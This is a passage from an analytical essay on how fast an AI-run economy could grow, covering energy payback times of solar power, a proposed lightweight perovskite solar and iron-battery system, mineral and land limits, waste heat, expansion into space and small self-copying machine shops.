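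A reader of Forethought's analysis on LessWrong objected that a superintelligence would learn faster than its learning curves imply, since they come from human industries. It would need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience, so costs should halve after fewer doublings of cumulative output. The reply from Forethought's side was that this would probably be a one-time gain. If an AI learned ten times as much from each robot, it would reach the same doubling time with 10 billion robots that humans would reach with 100 billion. After that, halving costs would take as many doublings as before.

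The reader answered that skill can change more than the starting point of a learning curve. Ten-year-olds making robots might never get them to work, however many they built. Engineers who know modern physics can get a rope bridge right on the first attempt, while earlier builders had to fail a great many times first. The reply accepted that human learning might plateau while an AI's continued, and that an AI's curve could be steeper if human curves flatten because people struggle with complexity.

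The two versions are hard to tell apart at first. With *d* at three, a one-time tenfold gain in learning would immediately more than double the growth rate, and output would become infinite after 2.0 years instead of 4.3. Halving *d* to 1.5 would shorten the time to 2.2 years. After 13 doublings, however, the doubling time would be about eight days in the first case and less than a day in the second.

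The one-time version is the safer assumption, because nobody has data on a learner much better than human industry. But there is good reason to expect at least that much, since robots could share everything they learned immediately, while human workers and companies pass on their experience imperfectly. One study that Lafond and colleagues review found that shipyards in the Second World War gained only a little from one another's experience.

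In either version, an AI would still have to wait for physical tests. Engineers can shorten some of them by using heavier loads or higher temperatures, but they have to know the part would fail in the same way under normal use.

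## Energy payback time: how soon power systems repay the energy that built them

Companies will always need energy to make steel, aluminium and plastic, however much they learn from experience. An economy that runs on solar power can therefore grow no faster than its panels can supply the energy to make more panels. This limit is set by the energy payback time, which is the time an energy system needs to deliver as much energy as it took to build it.

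### The limit on growth

Suppose a solar panel takes 300 kilowatt-hours to make and delivers one kilowatt-hour a day. Its payback time is 300 days. A thousand such panels deliver 1,000 kilowatt-hours a day, and if people used all of it to make panels, they would get about 3.3 new ones a day. The stock would grow by one part in 300 each day. In general,

growth rate ≤ 1 / energy payback time.

A payback time of 300 days limits growth to 1.2 a year, which means a doubling time of at least seven months. The limit holds even if everything except energy is free, and any energy that goes to homes, trains or computers slows growth further.

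### Payback times today

*An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (Smith, Sekar and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a large benchmark solar farm in Kansas takes 0.6 years to repay the energy needed to make, install, maintain and scrap it. The payback time ranges from 0.5 years in Arizona to 1.2 in Seattle. The 2025 *Photovoltaics Report* from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, gives 0.9 years for southern Europe and 1.1 for northern Europe. The latest edition (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) still gives about a year.

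The studies behind these figures count each unit of electricity from a solar panel as three, because a conventional power station burns about three units of fuel to generate one unit of electricity. This makes solar power look better than it would in an all-solar economy. Removing that credit raises the Kansas farm's payback time to about 1.9 years, which is too high because much of the energy that goes into a panel is also electricity, and the studies count that as three times as much too. The true figure for an all-solar economy lies between 0.6 and 1.9 years. Binder separately calculates 1.6 years from the American production tables.

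His comparison of life-cycle studies gives payback times of around a year across present-day ways of producing energy. For power stations that burn fuel, the energy used to build them is only part of the energy they use. Smith and colleagues find that a solar farm uses 0.05 to 0.12 units of energy for each unit of electricity it delivers over its life, while fossil power uses roughly ten times as much.

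### Electrifying with today's technology

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much giving up fossil fuels would slow growth. Binder replaces the coal, oil and gas that each industry buys with electricity, using one unit of electricity for every three units of fuel because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. This raises electricity demand by 42%. He then breaks down the projected cost of each type of power station into steel, electronics, construction and other goods, and recalculates the growth rate.

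| Year of the costs | Nuclear | Wind | Solar with four-hour batteries | Solar without storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 2030 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 2035 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

*Growth rate per year if one source supplied all electricity, with plants running day and night, before delays. With today's fuels it is 0.79.*

At 2030 costs, the doubling time rises from about 10 months with today's fuels to 17 with nuclear power and 18 with solar and batteries. The assumption that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel is reasonable for vehicles but too optimistic for furnaces and kilns, which waste much less energy when they turn fuel into heat. Four hours of storage also doesn't last through a night, so factories that run around the clock would need more batteries than the table includes. Both points suggest the real slowdown would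 be larger.

Nuclear power looks slightly better than solar with batteries only because the table leaves out delays. Umweltbundesamt (2026), the German environment agency, concludes that nuclear power takes too long to build and costs too much to be a quick option for cutting emissions. That judgement assumes human builders and regulators, and robots might do better. But in an economy growing at 0.5 a year, an average delay of three years between investing capital in a nuclear plant and producing power would effectively multiply the capital needed by 4.5. Solar farms can start producing in sections, so they lose much less to delays.

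Binder also calculates a payback time for every industry, which is how long the industry's capital takes to make enough of its own product to replace that capital, including the amount its suppliers use. Each industry's payback time limits growth in the same way as the energy payback time.

| Industry | Payback time with today's fuels | Payback time with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
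| Electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

*After removing offices and other capital that only human staff need.*

Today's power stations generate the electricity used to replace them in only a month, partly because the steel mills and trucks used to build them run mostly on fuel. In an all-electric economy, the power industry has to supply that energy as well, and solar farms need more capital for each unit of electricity. The payback time rises to 19 months, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. Growth for the whole economy falls from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, so electricity becomes the main constraint.

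### The least energy that materials need

Making materials with less energy would shorten the payback time, but chemistry sets a minimum. Iron ore, for example, is iron bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes at least as much energy as they could have released by combining. Chemists call the minimum for a whole process, from natural raw materials to finished product, its Gibbs free energy.

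| Material | Energy used today, MJ per kg | Minimum, MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |

*MJ is a megajoule, or 0.28 kilowatt-hours.*

The figures for energy use overstate the room for improvement because they include the fuel that power stations burn to make electricity. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, or 54 megajoules per kilogram, which is less than twice the theoretical minimum. The best iron and aluminium plants both use at most about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed this.

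Copper ore usually contains sulphur, and burning off the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the metal takes, so in theory the process could release energy overall. In practice, producing copper uses energy, because miners have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Making titanium takes far more energy than the theoretical minimum, but every attempt to replace the current process has failed.

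Getting closer to the minimum energy needed to make a material usually takes more equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat. This would often be a bad investment in an economy where capital earns 60% a year or more. Better chemistry could therefore cut the energy needed to make a kilogram of material by perhaps half, and any larger saving has to come from using less material.

### A solar farm designed to last one year

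A modern solar panel weighs 11.6 kilograms per square metre, according to Fraunhofer ISE. Glass makes up about two-thirds of this, the aluminium frame an eighth, and the silicon that produces the electricity less than 3%. Most of the weight protects the silicon for decades. An economy that doubles every few months would gain little from a panel that lasts decades, so Binder designed a solar power system in which every part needs to last only one year.

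His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, including the steel staples that hold it to the ground. Machines would unroll it across a field, the way farmers lay plastic sheeting over crops. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a micrometre thick is enough. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one infrared. Thin coats of aluminium oxide keep out moisture, which destroys perovskite.

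One square metre of the film takes about 4.1 megajoules to make, about half of it for the plastic. In a sunny place, sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. A film that converts a quarter of this to electricity, and loses a fifth of the output to dirt, heat and wiring, delivers 40 watts. Making the film therefore takes about 0.1 megajoules for each watt it delivers.

The rest of the system has three parts:

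- **Cables and converters.** Copper cables carry the current up to 50 metres to a converter in the middle of each one-hectare field, which raises the voltage for the journey to the factories. Binder uses silicon switches in the converters because the better material, silicon carbide, grows too slowly.
- **Power lines.** Aluminium wires on steel towers carry the electricity at 500,000 volts above and below ground. Higher voltages need less aluminium but taller towers, and the total is lowest around this level.
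- **Batteries.** Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, and discharging lets the iron rust. These batteries return only about 55% of the energy put in, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion, but lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material for the same storage. Iron ore costs almost nothing to supply.

Batteries let a power line carry a steady current day and night. Without them, the line must carry the full midday peak and sits idle at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much aluminium. Batteries therefore shorten the system's energy payback time if the factories are far away, but lengthen it if they are close.

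For a distance of 1,000 kilometres with batteries, the energy adds up as follows.

| Part | Energy to build, MJ per watt delivered | Days to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Solar film | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.572 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

One watt delivers 0.0864 megajoules a day, so it repays the 0.90 megajoules used to build it in 10.4 days. The film needs 0.154 megajoules instead of 0.1 because extra panels make up for losses in the batteries and the line. Building the power line takes more than half of the energy. Without a line, the system would repay its energy in 4.3 days, and with a 3,000-kilometre line, in 28 days. If every material took only the minimum energy to make, the system with a 1,000-kilometre line would repay its energy in 3.4 days.

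Ordinary improvement would fall far short of these figures. Fraunhofer ISE reports that the payback time of silicon panels has fallen 15.7% with each doubling of cumulative output. At that rate, cutting it from one year to ten days would take about 21 more doublings, which means producing about two million times as many panels as have ever been made. Binder's estimate instead depends on switching to a different kind of panel.

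### From a ten-day payback to a sixteen-day doubling

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the power system to double in 7 days if energy were the only input needed and new capacity began producing power without delay. Both assumptions are too optimistic, so doubling would take longer.

Materials take time to pass through furnaces, rolling mills and assembly, and a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. The average delay, weighted by energy, is 2.4 days. In the delay equation for a one-good economy, this lowers the growth rate from 35 to 29 a year and raises the doubling time to about 9 days.

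The factories that make the grid also take energy to build. An aluminium smelting cell designed to last a year embodies about 2,600 gigajoules, and the aluminium it makes in that year embodies 62,000. The cell therefore has to run for about 16 days before its aluminium embodies as much energy as the cell does. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, because the energy used to build the cell is spread over a full year of output. When the economy doubles every two weeks, most cells are only a few weeks old, so that energy is spread over the little aluminium they have made so far.

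Binder made this calculation for all 36 processes that the grid needs. The growth rate *g*, measured per day, then solves

*g* × (10.4 + 154 × *g*) = 1.

The 10.4 is the energy in the grid itself. The 154 is the sum of the factories' contributions, almost half of which come from aluminium smelting and the fabrication of transmission towers. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day. At that rate the bracket equals 18.7 rather than 10.4, so counting the factories nearly doubles the payback time.

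| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in the grid | 35 | 7 days |
| Grid, with processing delays | 29 | 9 days |
| Grid and factories, without delays | 20 | 13 days |
| Grid and factories, with processing delays and the time to build the factories | 16 | 16 days |

The last row assumes that robots can build most of the factories in two to three weeks, and those that run hottest, such as aluminium smelters, in five weeks. It also assumes that the factories stand next to one another.

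### How wrong the design could be

Nobody has built this system, and several parts of it have never worked for a year.

Perovskite is the most obvious worry in Binder's design. The best laboratory perovskite cells convert 26.9% of sunlight, according to Philipps and Warmuth, and stacked pairs like Binder's have reached 28%. He assumes 25% for a finished panel, which is at the top of what he considers likely, but a drop to 22% would add only a few hours to the payback time. Lifespan is a bigger problem. Companies don't yet make stacked perovskite panels at scale, and a thin plastic film protects the cells far less than glass does. But the film repays its own energy in 1.8 days, so replacing it every three months instead of every year would take only 2% of the system's output, and replacing it every month would take 6%. The design can therefore tolerate a much shorter film life than Binder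 assumes, as long as robots can lay new film cheaply.

The batteries need a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, a small fraction of a year. If it fails, Binder proposes using a simpler one, which would lower the share of energy the batteries return from 55% to about 50%. This would also have a small effect.

Weather has a larger effect, because the batteries hold only about 12 hours of output, enough for a night but not for a cloudy day. Storing two full days of output would raise the payback time from 10.4 to 16.5 days. Sites far from the equator would need even more storage, or longer power lines, to get through winter. Distance from the factories matters more than sunshine. A site next to the factories with half as much sun would pay back in about 6.6 days, sooner than a sunny site 1,000 kilometres away.

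The film also has to lie flat on open ground. At 1,000 kilometres with batteries, supplying the roughly 18 terawatts the world uses today would take about 680,000 square kilometres of film, roughly the area of Texas, and robots would have to lay it all again every year. Binder's energy budget includes laying the film and putting up towers but not clearing or levelling land. The omission is probably small in a desert and larger almost anywhere else.

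Transport could slow growth more than any of these problems. Materials make two or three journeys between the mine and the field, and even a few days' wait at each would take longer than the processing. With 12 days lost at every step, Binder's designs still double in about a month or less. If everything waited half a year, as new buildings do in his estimate for today's production methods, the doubling time would rise to about two months.

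The engineering estimates are the least reliable inputs. The AI model Claude helped design the system, sized the lightest factory that could carry out each process, and estimated how long each factory would take to build. Binder compared ten of these factories with the American industries that do similar work today. Two were heavier than their modern counterparts and most of the others were up to six times lighter, but the transport fleet was 19 times lighter, mainly because trucks today spend so much time parked. When he repeated the calculation with the capital that American industries actually use, the doubling time before delays rose from 13 days to 32.

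That check covers the factories but not the design of the grid. If the grid and its factories took three times as much energy as Binder estimates, the equation would give a doubling time of 29 days, and with ten times as much energy it would give 81 days. His exact figures therefore deserve little trust, but it is fairly safe to conclude that a power system could double within a few months, provided that robots do the work and new capital is put to use quickly. That is still much faster than any estimate based on existing production methods.

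### What holds growth back once energy is cheap

Even with a power system that can double in 16 days, the economy would take much longer to double. When Binder set the energy inputs in the American tables to zero, as if energy were free, growth rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. At that rate, the economy would take five and a half months to double, ten times as long as the power system.

Solar power that took less energy to build would still greatly speed up growth in an economy that had given up fossil fuels. Growth there is 0.48 a year with today's solar farms, and could come close to 1.5 with a system that took only days to generate the energy used to build it.

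Once energy is free, the industries that make capital goods, especially machine tools and steel, determine how fast the economy can grow. The machine-tool industry could replace its own capital in 29 days if buildings, steel and trucks were free. But each of these industries has to supply the others as well as itself, so the economy as a whole can take months to double even when every industry has a payback time of a month or less.

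Lighter and shorter-lived designs might speed up these industries as they do the power system. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which need long supply chains and precise manufacturing. The least energy, material and time they require is also harder to work out than for a sheet of plastic or a length of wire.

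Chips are the clearest example, because an advanced chip spends 90 days in the factory. If the economy doubled every 16 days, it would grow about 50-fold in that time, so the chip would effectively cost 50 times as much as one that was ready at once. At a growth rate of 1.5 a year, the same wait would raise the cost by only 45%.

Even the solar design depends on chips, because its converters contain silicon switches. These are simpler than advanced chips and take only about 1% of the energy in the grid. But if the switches and the factories that make them were each delayed by 90 days, the doubling time, not counting other delays, would rise from 13 days to about 20. A robot contains many more parts that are slow to make. Binder's 16-day figure also leaves out the energy and time needed to build the robots' own factories and supply chains.

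## Minerals, sunlight and waste heat: limits on size

A power system that doubled every 16 days would soon run out of places to put solar panels. Payback times and construction lags limit how fast an economy can grow, while supplies of ore, land and sunlight limit how large it can become. A limit on size is easiest to express in doublings. A resource that could support an economy 1,000 times today's size allows about ten, however long each takes.

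Finding twice as much ore or land allows only one more doubling, so the number of possible doublings changes little when resource estimates change. Fuel, unlike ore or land, is used up by burning, and when fuel use doubles at a steady pace, each doubling period consumes as much as all the time before it. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, list resources of coal, oil, gas and uranium that would last about 1,000 years at today's rate of energy use. If energy use doubled every year, they would last nine and a half years.

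Herrmann-Pillath (2025) argues in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* that such limits rule out explosive growth, because computing turns energy into heat, people use more computing as computers become more efficient, and faster product cycles use more material. These points may be true, but they would prevent fast growth only if the limits were close, and the essay gives no numbers for how close they are.

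### Poorer ores and scarcer oil

Long before a resource runs out, extracting it takes more equipment, and this slows growth. Binder's main estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for this by doubling the capital that mines and wells need, but he also tries larger increases.

| Capital needed per unit extracted | All mining, oil and gas | Oil and gas only | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only |
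|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 times | 0.70 (1.0 years) | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 5 times | 0.50 (1.4 years) | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 10 times | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 20 times | 0.17 (4.2 years) | 0.23 | 0.75 |

*Growth rate per year, with some doubling times in brackets. Plants run day and night, before construction lags.*

Metals are a minor limit on size because mining makes up only about 4% of the supply chain behind investment. Poorer ore also raises only part of the cost of producing metal. If the ore contains half as much metal, miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock, but the smelter still receives the same concentrate.

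Copper is the bulk metal most likely to become scarce. The average ore grade has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% now. Nearly all of the 800 million tonnes ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy's capital with today's designs would take about 800 million more. Binder estimates that copper mining would then need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as it does now, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times today's size.

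He doubts the last figure himself, with good reason. A tenfold economy would need about 7 billion tonnes of new copper, more than the 5 to 6 billion thought to exist in all deposits, including undiscovered ones. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

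Builders would therefore have to replace most copper before the economy had grown tenfold. Aluminium is the obvious substitute, since it makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium wire that carries the same current is thicker than a copper one but weighs half as much, and an aluminium-wound motor is about 1.3 times as large as a copper-wound one. Iron is much less of a problem, although a fast-growing economy needs far more of it, because even the poorest ores that companies mine are about half as rich as the best.

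Oil is harder to replace because burning destroys it. Binder puts the remaining recoverable oil at about 1,500 billion barrels, roughly as much as people have already extracted. He estimates that doubling the world's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels and that a fivefold increase would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Nachtrieb and Smith use the International Energy Agency's figure of 6,160 billion barrels. That would be enough for a fivefold increase but probably not for a tenfold one, so four times as much oil would allow only one or two more doublings of capital.

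Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger, and coal for much longer, though Binder warns that burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy short of oil could switch to nuclear power, or to solar panels and batteries, and still grow by about 0.5 a year, rather than keep drilling until growth fell to 0.23. Switching would be worthwhile once wells needed five to ten times as much capital.

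### Minerals for solar power

Binder estimated how much of each element would be needed to build his one-year solar film, with its cables, power lines and batteries, at four scales. The smallest, 18 terawatts (TW), is close to the world's present energy use of about 20 TW. The largest, 6,000 TW or 6 petawatts (PW), would require covering all the land on Earth.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Power at which reserves run out |
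|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

*Millions of tonnes, except in the last column.*

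Reserves are the deposits companies could mine at a profit today. Resources also include deposits too poor or too uncertain to count as reserves. Reserves grow when prices rise or prospectors look harder, so using up today's reserves would not mean an element had run out. For example, iodine reserves are 6.3 million tonnes, but resources are at least 90 billion tonnes. Companies could also extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost.

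Binder argued in his interview with Moorhouse that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier, and for most of these elements the argument is sound. Caesium is the most difficult case. The film needs it only in the layers that absorb light, and Binder thinks designs without it should be possible, but he does not provide one. Nickel could come from the sea floor. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific holds an estimated 270 million tonnes in loose nodules, about twice the reserves on land. Nobody had mined the nodules commercially by 2025, mainly because the International Seabed Authority had not finished its rules.

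Binder is too optimistic about copper, which he expects to run short only after panels cover most of the land. By his own figures, reserves would run out at 1.1 PW, when panels covered less than a fifth of the land. The 1,500 million tonnes he lists as resources would run out at 1.7 PW. His claim holds only if miners can also find and extract most of the undiscovered copper, or if builders use more aluminium instead.

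Recycling would help little during fast growth. If the system doubled every year and each part lasted a year, scrap could supply at most half of the material for new panels. If it doubled every 16 days, scrap would supply almost none. Once growth stopped, recycling would become essential, because a 1 PW system would need 884 million tonnes of copper a year for replacements, 38 times what mines produce now. Even if recyclers recovered 99% of the iodine, the remaining losses would use up today's reserves in about seven years. An economy near its maximum size would probably go back to panels that last for decades.

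### Land and sunlight

Covering all the world's land with solar panels would supply 6 PW, which is 8.4 doublings from today's 18 TW. Those doublings would take less than nine years at one a year and less than five months at one every 16 days. Covering the oceans with floating panels as well would add less than two more doublings. But panels on all the land would leave no room for farms, forests or cities. Panels on a tenth of it would supply 600 TW, which is five doublings from today.

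Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours that capturing 5 to 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would provide at least a million watts per person. If computers and robots were as efficient as human bodies, a million watts could run 50,000 AIs on 20 watts each, or 10,000 robots on 100 watts each.

Even 5% of the sunlight is 10 PW, more than Binder's film would supply if it covered all the land. Shulman's budget therefore needs much more efficient panels, or panels at sea as well. With panels on a tenth of the land, each person would have about 75,000 watts, which is still 30 times what the average person uses now and enough for 3,750 such AIs.

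### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that people use turns into heat, whether it drives a train or runs a computer. Power stations that use coal or uranium add heat to the planet because they release energy that would otherwise have stayed underground. Sunlight would warm the ground anyway, and a solar panel turns part of it into electricity, which becomes heat later, wherever it is used.

Solar panels still add some heat if they are darker than the ground they cover (Balbi and Lingam 2024, *Waste Heat and Habitability*). Suppose that 200 watts of sunlight fall on each square metre of desert, which reflects 30% and absorbs 140 watts. If Binder's film reflected only 10%, it would absorb 180 watts and deliver 40 of them as electricity. It would therefore add 40 watts of heat, or one for every watt of electricity, compared with about three for a nuclear plant. Over forests or oceans, which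 reflect much less sunlight than deserts, the film would add little heat or none.

The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so waste heat would reach one watt per square metre if people used energy at a rate of 510 TW, about 25 times the present rate. Energy use could therefore double four times before reaching that level. Waste heat now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases people have put into the air trap 2.7, almost 70 times as much.

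Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming from the fact that a planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. The Earth's surface averages 288 kelvin (15°C) and the planet absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. If people add *q* watts per square metre, then

warming = 288 × [(1 + *q*/238)^(1/4) − 1].

| Warming | Likely effect | Heat added per square metre | Total power | Doublings from today |
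|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3°C | Small | 1 watt | 0.5 PW | 4.7 |
| 6°C | Possible collapse of biodiversity | 20 watts | 10 PW | 9 |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for people | 42 watts | 22 PW | 10 |
| 42°C | The planet starts to lose its water | 172 watts | 88 PW | 12 |

*If all the energy comes from fuels and reactors.*

The effect of waste heat would go from barely noticeable to disastrous in just over four doublings. The formula probably understates the warming, because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by about 3°C. At that rate, 6°C of warming would take only 8 watts per square metre, which the economy would reach a little more than one doubling sooner than the formula implies. The oceans would delay the warming, so an economy that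 added 10 PW of heat would warm the planet by roughly 0.7°C in the first year.

### Two alarming estimates

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, warn that without radical intervention, accumulating heat will push the Earth past a critical threshold of 1.5°C of warming in less than 6.5 years. They calculate that the remaining 0.3°C of warming would take 1.42 × 10^23 joules, and divide that by the Earth's current net gain of 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year.

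The division is correct, but the result measures the effect of greenhouse gases, with almost no contribution from AI. All human energy use releases about 6.3 × 10^20 joules a year, which is 3% of the heat that the Earth is gaining, and would take more than 200 years to supply the 1.42 × 10^23 joules. AI is a tiny part of that energy use, since it used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Zhu and Zhu themselves write that carbon emissions drive the imbalance and that heat from AI is still a minor factor.

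Their deadline would be about right for an economy that doubled its energy use every year and got all its energy from fuels or reactors. Its waste heat would add up to 1.42 × 10^23 joules in a little over seven years.

Nachtrieb and Smith also start from AI's growth, but they look much further ahead. They calculate when energy use would reach each of five limits.

| Limit | Years at 15% growth | Years if energy use doubles annually |
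|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 60 | 13 |
| Waste heat raises the Earth's surface to 100°C | 67 | 14 |
| All fuels, including deuterium from the oceans for nuclear fusion | 147 | 34 |
| All the Sun's output | 204 | 44 |
| Expansion between stars at the speed of light | 237 | 45 |

The order in which the limits are reached is more informative than the dates. Deuterium holds over 20 million times as much energy as all the other fuels combined, but fusing it on Earth would boil the oceans long before it ran out.

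The dates in the 15% column are too early if only AI grows that fast, because Nachtrieb and Smith apply the growth rate of data centres to all energy use from the start. At 15% a year, AI alone would take about 40 years to use as much energy as the whole world uses now.

The paper's date for the 100°C limit, however, is slightly late, because it implies a starting temperature of about 255 kelvin (−18°C), which the Earth would have without any greenhouse effect. Starting from the real temperature brings the limit one doubling closer. In any case, the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached 100°C, as *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out.

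### Staying within the heat limit

Governments could respond to the heat limit by requiring solar power instead of fuels and reactors, which in the desert example would cut the added heat by about two-thirds. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere and sunshades in space, though these would leave less sunlight for panels. Shulman compares waste heat to climate change, because one country's heat warms everyone. He suggests that states could receive heat quotas, perhaps in proportion to their populations.

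Quotas would be harder to agree on if the economy were growing quickly. At one doubling a year, the world would go from one watt per square metre to 20 in a little over four years, about one term of an elected government. Quotas would also only hold the economy at a safe size, so further growth would have to happen somewhere else.

### Leaving the Earth

The rest of the solar system receives about 2 billion times as much sunlight as the Earth, according to Shulman, and has proportionally more room to shed heat. That would allow about 31 more doublings. To use all that sunlight, people would have to surround the Sun with a vast number of orbiting solar collectors, an idea the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960.

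The energy would have to be used in space, because sending it to Earth would add heat to the planet, just as a reactor does. But computers do not need to be on Earth. Shulman imagines AI researchers running on chips in orbit and sending back results, such as designs for new drugs.

Cooling computers in orbit is less of a problem than Zhu and Zhu suggest. They doubt that moving computers there would help, because a vacuum carries heat away poorly and launches use a lot of energy. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a flat black sheet facing the Sun absorbs about 1,360 watts per square metre. If it radiates from both sides, its temperature settles at about 58°C, even if chips attached to it use all the electricity it generates. A solar collector can therefore act as its own radiator.

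Launches are a more serious obstacle, at least until factories in space can use material from the Moon or asteroids. If the first such factories amounted to a millionth of the industry on Earth, they would need 20 doublings to match it, or 20 years at one doubling a year. An economy doubling that fast on Earth would cover all the land in less than nine years. Growth would therefore slow sharply unless people began building in space early or kept sending machines there from Earth.

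Distance would also slow the growth of the factories in space. In the one-good model, an economy that could grow at a rate of 1 a year without delays would grow at only 0.57 a year if everything it built spent a year in transit. Its doubling time would rise from about 8 months to 15.

Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits growth. If people settled every star within a certain distance of the Sun, the energy available to them would be proportional to the volume of that sphere, and so to the cube of its radius. A 1% increase in the radius would add about 3% more energy, so

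growth rate = 3 × speed of expansion / radius.

An economy cannot expand through space faster than light, so one growing 3% a year could keep up that pace only until the sphere it occupied had a radius of 100 light years. An economy that doubled every year would reach its limit at 4.3 light years, roughly the distance to the nearest other star. If its ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, it would reach the limit at 0.43 light years, short of any other star, so the yearly doubling would have to end within the solar system.

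Once the economy was expanding at the speed of light, its energy could grow no faster than the cube of time. Doubling it would require a radius 26% larger, so each doubling would take 26% longer than the one before. After a century, the economy would be growing 3% a year, about as fast as the world economy does now, and after a thousand years, 0.3% a year. The galaxy's stars lie in a fairly flat disc, so once the sphere was wider than the disc is thick, energy growth would fall closer to the square of time.

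## The fastest possible self-copying: small machines, organisms and nanotechnology

The faster an economy's machines could copy themselves, the sooner it would reach the limits on its size. Better engineering could presumably cut the doubling time below the four to eight months that known methods might allow. Estimates of the fastest possible pace rely mostly on the facts that small machines work faster than large ones and that some living things double in hours.

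### Why smaller machines work faster

A cutting tool can move through steel only so fast before it overheats, and this speed is about the same on a small lathe as on a large one. If a lathe and the parts it makes are five times smaller in every dimension, the tool has a fifth as far to travel, so it finishes each part in a fifth of the time. Both the lathe and the parts weigh 125 times less, so the small lathe makes its own weight in parts five times as often.

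Freitas and Merkle (2004), in their survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, expect that for a given design, the time a whole factory takes to copy itself will be proportional to its length, and so to the cube root of its mass.

Some processes don't follow this rule. The time heat takes to spread through a solid is proportional to the square of its thickness, so a part one-fifth as thick warms through 25 times faster. That helps with baking and drying, but small objects also lose heat faster, so it is hard to keep metal molten in a very small furnace. Chemical reactions take as long in a small, well-stirred tank as in a large one. Making an advanced chip takes the same steps however small the robot it controls.

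### A machine shop that copies itself in five weeks

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Feynman, 2024), a LessWrong post by an engineer, applies the scaling rule to a machine shop. It describes an "Autofac", a metal box one metre on each side that weighs 50 kilograms. The box contains a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall, a lathe, a milling machine, an oven and other metalworking tools, all about a fifth of the usual size. Most of the AI that runs the Autofac is in a distant data centre.

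Feynman first estimates that one machinist would need about a year to build all the machines in a full-size shop. He gets this figure by treating the machines' whole price, apart from the steel, as labour, and a professional machinist agreed with it.

| Step | Time to make one copy |
|---|---|
| One machinist, normal hours, full-size machines | 1 year |
| Machines a fifth of the size | 10 weeks |
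| Work day and night, about four times the hours | 2.6 weeks |
| Robot half as fast as a person | 5 weeks |

At full size, the copy would take about 25 weeks. After two years, one Autofac would have become about a million, weighing 50,000 tonnes in total, while one full-size robot shop would have become 16, weighing 100 tonnes in total. Small machines can also eventually make large things, because each Autofac can build a slightly larger one. Feynman advised doing nearly all the copying at the smallest size and scaling up at the end. He stopped at a fifth of full size because smaller machines would need techniques that only watchmakers use.

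The scaling argument is sound, but an Autofac copies only part of itself. It needs outside supplies of electricity and steel and, for each copy, a one-kilogram kit of electronics, wire, grinding wheels and other parts it can't make. In Feynman's plan, one Autofac becomes a billion in three years, so the outside economy would have to supply half a billion kits in the last five weeks. Steel is easier to supply, but only on a large scale. Feynman guesses that the smallest sensible furnace would melt a cubic metre at a time, and a mill with such a furnace could supply 15,000 Autofacs.

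Five weeks is therefore comparable to Binder's 29 days for the American machine-tool industry, which also assumes that other industries supply everything else.

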